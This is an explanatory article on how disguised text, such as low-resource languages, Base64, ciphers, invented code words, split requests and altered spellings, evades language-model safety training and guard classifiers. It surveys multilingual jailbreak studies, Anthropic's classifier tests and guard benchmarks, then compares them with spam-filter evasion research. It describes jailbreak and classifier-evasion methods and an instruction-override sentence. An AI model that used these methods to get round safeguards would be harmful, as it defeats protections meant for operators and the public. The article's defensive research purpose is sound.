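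The exceptions don't closely follow the amount of training text in each language. In the jailbreak tests, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text online, as well as in Swahili. On requests involving private information, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

The exercise also showed that an automatic judge can miss harmful answers, the opposite of the overcounting that garbled responses can cause. The judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge rated the response as safe because of the warning. Models also produced more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so it is hard to tell whether they were safe in those languages or just incoherent.

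#### The newest open models

Neuwinger and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in October 2026. They took 200 harmful requests from a public collection, removed the words that made each one harmful, and translated the rest into 59 languages. They then filled the gaps with various harmful terms directly in each language. A language model judged the responses. They also replaced the harmful terms with innocent ones to see how often models refused harmless requests. The table covers six of the eight models they tested.

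| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo would have seemed perfectly safe if tested only in English. Llama, by contrast, is most vulnerable in English, which mismatched generalisation doesn't explain. Perhaps it answers less competently in other languages. The translated requests also contain new harmful terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The gap can also depend on which requests are used. On a second set, Gemma's rate was higher in translation (3.2%) than in English (0.8%).

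GPT-OSS is safe partly because it refuses so much. The 31.8% may overstate this, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Qwen3.5 has the best combination of results, with hardly any harmful answers in any form and few unnecessary refusals.

Qwen3.5's average failure rate of 0.4% over 59 languages leaves little room for one or two in which it fails badly. If all its failures had occurred in a single language, the rate there would have been about 24% (59 × 0.4%). An older model from the same developer, Qwen2.5-14B from 2024, did far worse than that in several languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that it complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

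That study used WildGuard, an automatic classifier, so the highest figures may include answers of little use. The two Qwen models also differ in size and faced different tests, but the gap probably still narrowed a great deal between them. Belarusian may have done better than Bashkir and Tajik because it is closely related to Russian, which has far more training text. All three use Cyrillic letters, so the alphabet can't explain the difference.

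For many low-resource languages, though, the gap was still wide in 2026. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. Some of the remaining responses may have been confused rather than harmful, as GPT-4's were in Hmong.

### Training in more languages

If gaps in safety training are the cause, filling them should help. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by further training several smaller open models, in 44 languages, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. They then trained each model to prefer the better response in pairs of its own responses.

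Across languages, the share of requests that got harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B and from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. These results support the explanation better than the 2023 experiments could, because this time the researchers changed the training themselves and measured the result.

The extra training harmed the models in different ways. Olmo refused 2.7% of harmless requests before it and 19.8% after. Llama's rate rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%, but its score on a school mathematics test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues think the ordinary instructions they mixed into the training may have caused part of this drop, in which case better material could prevent some of it.

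The models also improved in languages that the extra training had left out, by nearly as much as in the 44 it included. You wouldn't expect that if a model learned to refuse separately in each language, as in a simple version of mismatched generalisation. Training in many languages seems to teach a model that the language of a request doesn't matter. This would make sense if models already recognise harm in the omitted languages and only fail to act on it, as argued in the study of three small models. Speakers of languages with too little text for a training set could therefore benefit too, provided that the model understands those languages.

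## How well do current safeguards read disguised text?

Disguised text can still get past safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found it to be among the most consistently effective kinds of attack on seven language models. Many companies therefore add guard models, which also have to recognize disguised text.

### Guarding the request, the answer or the exchange

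Suppose a chatbot's operator forbids insults, and a user asks in Base64 for an insult about a colleague called Sam. An input guard that can't decode Base64 lets the request through, but an output guard can still block the model's answer, "Sam is an idiot".

The user can try to avoid this by asking for the answer in Base64 too. The output guard then receives "U2FtIGlzIGFuIGlkaW90", which it can't check unless the operator decodes it first.

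A private code is harder to deal with. If the user tells the model that "lamp" means "idiot" for the rest of the conversation, the model can write "Sam is a lamp". The answer contains only ordinary words, so a guard that reads nothing else can't detect the insult. A guard that reads only the request may detect that someone is setting up a code, but it has to allow or block the request before the model has written anything. A guard that reads the whole exchange can connect the definition to the answer.

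### Written rules and invented examples

Anthropic has published detailed tests of the guards around its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one guard for inputs and one for outputs, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are language models further trained to classify text. The "constitution" is a written list of rules about what is allowed, which permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

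A language model without safety training writes requests and answers to fit the rules, which gives the developers a large training set without collecting real conversations. They then translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these methods. This is a form of adversarial training. The input classifier also learns to block requests that try to set up a code or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the request. This is meant to stop private codes that the output classifier would miss.

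Claude's users read an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. This safeguard also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. In the first large test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant briefly seemed to have beaten the whole system.

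For that test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. No submitted method got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use in a product. Participants tried encodings and many other methods, but the highest-scoring reports mostly relied on innocent-sounding paraphrases or on getting very long answers, which did well under the grading rules.

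Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller, less restrictive classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. They tested these on thousands of generated attacks, which included ciphers, translations and some types of disguise absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

Both percentages combine all kinds of attack. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had removed attacks that failed even on a model without safety training. They also used their collection of attacks to set the classifiers' thresholds, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low.

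The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the classifiers probably affect chemistry students more than most users. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

### A week of public attacks

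In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude protected in this way. Its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it over seven days, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

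Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings among the most successful strategies and says participants used them to get round the output classifier. Replacing dangerous terms with harmless words also worked, as did role-play and instructions meant to override the system's own. Disguised words clearly contributed to the breaches, but it is impossible to tell how much, because the page doesn't give a success rate for each strategy or list the ones the four successful participants used.

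The test made things easier for the attackers in some ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, much as the researchers who tried "idiiot" in 2017 could see exact scores on Perspective's website. Someone who meant to use the answer would have to find out by acting on it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after an attack.

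But the definition of success was strict. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's earlier test had looked only for universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks matter most because a person without training needs reliable answers to many questions and can't check the answers. That is a good reason to count universal jailbreaks separately, but it is less reassuring about experts, who may need only one answer.

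### Connecting the answer to the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses in a system that checks requests and answers separately. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier missed and the model put back together. The model could also answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals.

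The researchers replaced both guards with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with everything that came before. They used their existing input classifier without special training. Some of the improvement may still have come from greater reading ability, because the model that now checked the answers was larger than the old output classifier.

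The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which screened everything and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. This is a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers inside Claude while it processes the conversation. Claude has to produce those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

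`final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier`

If the probe gave an answer a score of 2 and the classifier gave it −1, where higher means more likely to be harmful, the combined score would be 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. The system would block the answer if this exceeded the threshold.

A probe could be particularly useful against disguised text. If Claude can decode a cipher that a separate classifier can't, the numbers the probe reads inside Claude may reflect the decoded meaning. Anthropic argues that attackers will find these numbers harder to manipulate than Claude's final answer. In tests on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and using both worked better than using either alone. The tests don't isolate ciphers or code words, so the advantage for disguised text in particular is still a guess.

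The table compares four versions. A method counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (separate guards = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
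| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

There were too few breaches to rank the newer systems. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight breaches in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. But the systems protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

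Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the early 2025 system to 0.05%. The researchers' own comparison of refusals shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The reduction in cost is less debatable, since the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

#### Universal jailbreaks found by experts

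No one in Anthropic's paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found dozens of vulnerabilities when testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

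The institute has also found that safeguards take longer to break than they used to. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, though they eventually succeeded with every system. It also reports that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Anthropic's classifiers have a similar priority and cover only a few kinds of weapon, so a disguised request for something else may have to get past only the model's safety training.

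A disguise that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of advanced science using two methods that split up the question and disguised the answer. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other, compared with about 25% for guessing. The gap between the methods suggests that attackers may find disguises that lower accuracy less.

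### Open guard models in Polish and Russian

Anyone can download an open guard model, so outside researchers can test it separately from a company's other defences. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, tested several on 900 Polish texts, mostly answers written by language models. They then made 1 to 20 random changes to each text, including typing errors, missing accents, extra or missing spaces and substituted characters.

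The table gives F1 scores averaged over the safe and unsafe texts. A program that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.44.

| Model | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on similar Polish texts | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| WildGuard | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The two guards that did best, PolyGuard and HerBERT, had training in Polish. PolyGuard's developers trained it in 17 languages, including Polish, while Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, none of them Polish, and WildGuard was developed for English. HerBERT is much smaller than the others, but Krasnodębska and colleagues had trained it on texts from the same collection as the test, which gave it an advantage. Adding more than 140,000 machine-translated or otherwise imported examples slightly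 improved HerBERT's score on the original texts, to 0.94, but reduced its score on those with altered spelling to 0.88.

These random errors are also a mild test, because nobody chose them to fool a guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) used more systematic disguises for Russian text, such as writing it in Latin letters, inserting symbols, or typing it with the keyboard set to English, which turns the greeting "привет" into "ghbdtn". The paper tested 15 guards on 345 harmful requests, and on a set of harmless ones, in plain Russian and in eight altered forms. The table shows results for six of the guards.

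| Guard | Harmful requests missed, plain | Harmful requests missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, plain | Harmless requests flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
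| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests when the text was altered, and several missed about twice as many. The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer, but they also flagged more harmless requests, so they may have treated strange-looking text as a sign of harm instead of reading it better. The table somewhat exaggerates the rise in false positives, because the plain harmless requests included many that the researchers didn't disguise. Of the 450 harmless requests they did disguise, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5% in plain Russian and 14% in altered form.

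Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test and used it while developing their own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Its good results are therefore weaker evidence than the results for other developers' guards, which did not have this advantage.

#### Are guards weaker outside English?

Oblakov and colleagues also tested the guards on 4,417 attempts to override a language model's instructions, in English and in Russian translation. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian, while Llama Guard 4 caught 66% in English and 53% in Russian. On a different collection of harmful requests, WildGuard caught 91% in English but 74% in Russian.

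Russian and Polish have far more text available for training than Zulu or Hmong. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) notes that most guard models are limited by a lack of specific multilingual training. Much of the evidence on less-used languages concerns the language models rather than their guard models. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that safety judgements for the same prompt agreed across 12 South Asian languages in only 12.8% of cases. Some models refused too many harmless requests in low-resource scripts, and others let harmful answers through.

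However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Poor translations can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), jailbreak success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu rose by about 30% when human translators replaced machine translation. The same problem could affect a guard tested only on machine-translated requests.

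### General language models as moderators

An operator can also use a general language model as the guard. Its training data usually includes more slang, languages and odd spellings than a small guard's. In the tests by Berezin and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised misspelled insults much better than specialised moderation systems did. In the Polish tests, however, PolyGuard-Qwen did better than all the GPT models on both the original and the altered texts, and GPT-4.1, which is larger than GPT-4o-mini, did much worse on altered text.

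Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted to act as a guard. Some versions of the prompted guard reasoned about the text first or received 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run, even though they were built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before its developers trained it for moderation, the very small model underlying HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 93% of the harmful requests in the Russian test, counting plain and altered requests together. After training, it missed 11%. The prompt also changed between those tests, so training may not explain the whole difference. Reading ability is useful, but a model also needs to learn what the operator allows.

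In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 general models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as moderators of Chinese text. They split characters into components or replaced the components with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") became 力口, or カロ in Japanese katakana. They kept only forms in which they could still recognise the original character, and made 176,916 comparisons between the models' decisions on original and altered texts.

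After the changes, the models missed on average 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the harmless ones. Altering the most important words hurt performance more than altering the text around them, and altering both raised the share of harmful texts missed by 12.5 points. The models' decisions also became less stable. Only 75.7% of the decisions that had been correct remained so, though accuracy fell by just 5 points because some wrong decisions became right.

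Warning the models about unusual characters hardly helped. With symbols from other scripts, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the alteration rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the text as an image raised that share to 80.7%, but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for characters split into components. Two of the models couldn't read images, so these figures don't cover exactly the same group. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them. This doesn't mean that people would have moderated the texts equally well, since annotators often disagreed about how to classify them even before the alteration.

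At least one Chinese moderation system is less sensitive. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested a specialised classifier for chats on 500 samples. The classifier's F1 score barely changed when the researchers wrote half of the content words in Pinyin or replaced up to half of all words with English. Both kinds of writing are common online, which may be why they caused less trouble than characters assembled from katakana.

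A guard that can read odd spellings may still miss a harmful request in normal spelling. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), accuracy fell from 91% on public test prompts to 24% on new ones that avoided explicitly harmful terms.

Users have to wait while a guard checks a request, so an operator can't use a guard that is too slow. In the tests by Oblakov and colleagues, typical times ranged from 14 to 243 milliseconds per request. A quarter of a second might be acceptable for a chatbot, but the delay adds up if the guard checks an answer repeatedly while the model writes it.

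### Which countermeasures have measured results?

Normalising the text before the guard reads it is an obvious response to encodings, but these studies provide little evidence of how well it works. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no such step. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to turn Base64 and other disguised answers back into plain English, but only to grade the attacks. An operator could do the same before an output check, which would work for a standard encoding but not for "Sam is a lamp".

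The evidence is better for improving what the guard can read. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, and that training on more kinds of altered text generally helped too. The exchange classifier's lower breach rate supports having the guard check the request and answer together.

Retraining on a particular disguise can also work. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful Russian requests typed with the wrong keyboard setting. It had trained on such text, but the program that produced the training examples treated six letters differently from the one that produced the test. After the developers matched the two programs and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They changed several things at once, so the correction to the letters may not explain all of the improvement.

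The released version also wrongly flagged 26% of harmless requests typed this way, more than for any other disguise, so someone who forgot to switch keyboards would run a considerable risk of a refusal. Over several rounds of training, the developers repeatedly found a trade-off between catching disguised harmful requests and not flagging disguised harmless ones.

Anthropic says it can also quickly update its written rules, generate new training examples and retrain its classifiers when someone finds a new attack. It gives no figures for how long this takes or how many attacks succeed in the meantime.

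It likewise suggests monitoring accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers. This could catch attackers even if a guard can't read every disguise, because most attackers fail many times before they find one that works. The participants in Anthropic's last test made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious breach. But real attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts or practise on another model first, and Anthropic hasn't published how many attackers this monitoring would catch.

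## Which lessons of the older contest carried over to language models?

Spam researchers had worked out a theory of disguise by 2004, nearly twenty years before the first reports of Base64 jailbreaks. Some of their claims, and some later ones about toxicity classifiers, are specific enough to compare with what happened to language models.

### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender, whereas developers usually train a classifier as if nobody will react to it. In the game, the sender loses something with each change to a message and gains something when the message gets through. The sender looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if the gain is greater than that loss.

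The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, then the standard method. It gives each word a weight, higher for words more typical of spam, and adds up the weights, much like the toy classifier for insults. Suppose an advertisement scores 3 points above the threshold, and "lecture", "thesis" and "regards" have weights of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.9. Adding all three lowers the score by 3.1 and gets the message through. If a delivered message is worth 20 to the sender and each added word takes away 1, the sender gains 17. An advertisement 40 points above the threshold would need more than 30 such words, which would take away more than the message is worth, so the sender wouldn't add them.

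The filter's developers can do the same calculation. For each incoming message, their improved filter works out which spam messages a sender would have changed into this one, and takes the probability of those messages into account. The researchers tested both filters on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The sender could add or replace up to 20 words.

| Filter | Disguise | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
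|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Words added | 481 | 2 |
| Improved | Words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Improved | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam got every message past the ordinary filter. The improved filter did slightly better on padded spam than the ordinary filter did on plain spam, and it blocked no legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer in this game rarely sends a message unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

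These results depend on generous assumptions. Each side knew what the other stood to gain or lose, and the sender knew exactly how the ordinary filter worked but didn't know that the developers had improved it. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, neither reached a stable strategy. Words that the sender used as padding became signs of spam, so the sender dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

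### The right harmless words

A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied senders who know much less about the filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but they set those weights differently. Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a sender would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

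| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common in ordinary English (best list) | 898 | 845 |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| By sending test messages (about 3,000 to 4,000) | 59 | 20 |
| By sending more tests to find the strongest words (over 60,000) | 29 | 9 |

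Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites the study as evidence that random or common words don't work against naive Bayes. In normal use, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a sender who could test it could fool it more easily. Good results on ordinary mail therefore didn't mean that a filter could resist a sender trying to evade it.

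Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found. Padding spam with the strongest words made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less of it and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters again blocked about as much as before the attack. But the new test messages used the same list of 1,000 words, so the experiment doesn't show how well the retrained filters would handle a different list.

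### Five claims about filters

The table lists six claims from the older contest. The sixth needs a longer argument.

| Claim | Source | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list every variant | Hosseini and colleagues | Yes, but it matters less |
| Training on known disguises protects poorly against new ones | Dalvi and colleagues; Gröndahl and colleagues | Partly |
| Wider filters flag more innocent text | Hosseini and colleagues; Lowd and Meek | Yes, for any one filter |
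| Harmless padding weakens detection | Lowd and Meek; Gröndahl and colleagues | Yes, though perhaps for a different reason |
| People share and reuse disguises that work | Lowd and Meek; Hosseini and colleagues | Yes |
| Readers' understanding limits disguise | Dalvi and colleagues; Gröndahl and colleagues | Only in part |

#### Listing every variant

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues thought it impractical to train a classifier on all variants of every word. The problem is larger for language models, whose users can also write in ciphers, other languages or a code they make up during the conversation. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) that blocking Base64 or one language may leave similar routes open.

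Disguising a word doesn't necessarily get it past a filter. A blocklist catches only the variants on it, but a language model that understands text well can recognise a spelling nobody listed, as GPT-4o did in 2025 with most misspelled insults.

#### Training on known disguises

Dalvi and colleagues observed in 2004 that once developers had updated filters to detect one set of tricks, spammers moved on to others. Gröndahl and colleagues found that retraining a classifier on some disguises barely helped it detect them. Retraining raised their word-based detector's score from 0.19 to 0.71 on leetspeak, but only from 0.00 to 0.02 on comments whose words were joined together. The detector treated each joined comment as a single long word, so training on one comment did not help it detect another.

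The results for language models are mixed. Williams-King and colleagues say that defences against one attack don't generalise well to others. Yet when Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages, the models also improved in languages left out of the training, and Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most generated attacks even though some of the disguises were new to them. A plausible reason is that a language model can often already interpret a new disguise and only has to learn how to respond to it, whereas the word-based detector could not interpret "youareanidiot" at all.

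#### Innocent text

Hosseini and colleagues warned that putting a spelling checker in front of a filter might increase false alarms. Lowd and Meek saw the same trade-off when they set their filters to block half as much legitimate mail and the filters became easier to fool. Language-model safeguards have also faced this trade-off. Anthropic's first prototype guard withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

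However, Anthropic's later systems refused far fewer harmless requests and appear to have had fewer breaches. The improved spam filter of 2004 also reduced both kinds of error. Adjusting one filter's threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but building a better filter can sometimes reduce both.

#### Padding

Gröndahl and colleagues argued that adding enough harmless text can, in principle, sway any text classifier. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that long inputs also weaken language models' safeguards. In tests by Berezin and colleagues, adding positive words fooled Llama Guard 3 far more often than GPT-4o.

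The effect of adding words carried over to language models, but the 2005 explanation for it may not have. Naive Bayes adds up a fixed weight for each word, so a spammer who knows the weights can calculate how many words to add. A language model interprets each word in the context of the others, and "dilute" describes what happens to its safeguards without explaining why.

#### Sharing

Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test messages would be worthwhile for a spammer if the resulting word list got ten million emails past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) presented a more hopeful picture for defenders, because filters varied so much that a single attack was less likely to work widely.

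Chatbots probably vary less, since a few companies' models serve a large share of users. According to Williams-King and colleagues, bloggers keep lists of working jailbreaks. For 22 months, until July 2024, users could override an operator's instructions to OpenAI's models by telling the models, in one short sentence, to disregard their earlier instructions. Although this command wasn't disguised, it shows how long a shared trick can last. But a company can also repair its model for everyone at once, as OpenAI may have done with Base64 in 2023.

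### Do readers still limit the disguise?

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. Gröndahl and colleagues likewise required a disguised text to stay readable, although they allowed that reading it might take effort. Fillies and colleagues quantified the same idea with their two curves.

A request to a language model doesn't have to be readable by a person. A user can write it in English and have a program turn it into Zulu or Base64 without being able to read either. Rando and colleagues explain why older research had a limit that jailbreaks lack. In a test of an image classifier, an altered picture of a cat must still show a cat, because replacing the cat with a dog would prove nothing. Similarly, "idiiot" is a successful disguise only if people still read it as an insult. A jailbreak is judged by the model's answer,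 so the request doesn't have to resemble anything a person would recognise.

Only one person needs to understand the answer to a jailbreak prompt, and that person can use a computer and take plenty of time. Free software decodes Base64 instantly and translates Zulu reasonably well. Someone who asked a chatbot for an answer has a reason to decode it, but a commenter who posted an insult in Base64 would lose nearly every reader because they would have no reason to bother. Disguised messages meant for strangers therefore had to stay easy to read. Private messages never had that limit, and two friends who agreed on a cipher could have used it in a filtered chat room in the 1990s.

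#### What the model can understand

Disguise still has a limit, but now it is the model that has to understand the request. Yong and colleagues' results for GPT-4 roughly fit the two curves. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 53% in Zulu, where GPT-4 still understood many requests but often failed to refuse them. It was lower in Hmong, at 29%, because GPT-4 often failed to understand the requests. The comparison is loose, since these languages aren't points on a single scale of disguise. But an attacker would have done best with enough disguise to avoid a refusal and not so much that the model couldn't understand, much as a commenter does when choosing how many words to disguise.

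The answer also has to be good enough to use. The disguises tested by Yong and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues made answers less detailed or less accurate. Decoding software can't fix such an answer, and a user who doesn't know enough to write it probably can't spot its mistakes either.

As models get better at reading odd text, this limit loosens. That favours attackers, as Wei and colleagues expected in 2023, but only if the safeguards don't keep up. Comment sections needed a filter that could read as well as a person, and developers couldn't build one. A chatbot's safeguard only has to read as well as another program, and the company that trained the model can build the safeguard from a similar model or use measurements taken inside the model itself. How heavily a user can disguise a request therefore depends less on what people can read than on how far the model's ability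 to understand disguised text exceeds that of its safeguards.

### Other differences between the two contests

#### How many successes the sender needs

Suppose a disguise works once in a thousand attempts. A spammer who sends ten million messages gets 10,000 through, and a filter that halves the success rate also halves the sales. Someone who wants one forbidden answer and tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it:

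`1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63`

This assumes that the attempts are independent. Halving the success rate reduces the chance of at least one success to 39%, and another thousand attempts bring it back to 63%. Rando and colleagues therefore distinguish average from worst-case safety. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved.

A thousand failed attempts are also easy to notice. Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a site could temporarily block users who repeatedly failed to get past its toxicity filter. Anthropic now similarly suggests monitoring accounts that keep setting off its classifiers.

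#### What the provider controls

A mail filter can check a message but can't change how its reader understands it, just as nobody could have trained the readers of a comment section not to understand "1d10t". A chatbot's provider can check both the request and the answer, stop the answer halfway, and retrain the model. The provider loses these advantages once it releases a model for anyone to download, because users can run it without the safeguards. They can also retrain it themselves, which Rando and colleagues count among attackers' new powers.

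Language models also have a weakness that spam filters lacked. An operator's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one continuous input, with no strict boundary between them. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with programs that confuse data with code, a security problem that has persisted for decades. A spammer could pad an email to lower its spam score, but couldn't instruct a naive Bayes filter to let it through.

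#### What a miss costs

Dalvi and colleagues considered one missed spam message relatively insignificant and a blocked legitimate message potentially disastrous. In their experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam message. For blocking a legitimate message it lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points. It should then block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed

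`(1 + cost of a wrong block) / (1 + cost of a miss)`

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong block and 1 for a miss, the threshold is 11/2, or odds of 5.5 to 1, so the filter blocks a message only if it is at least 85% likely to be spam. Raising the penalty for a wrong block to 1,000 raises the figure to 99.8%. If the penalty is instead 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a wrong block, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

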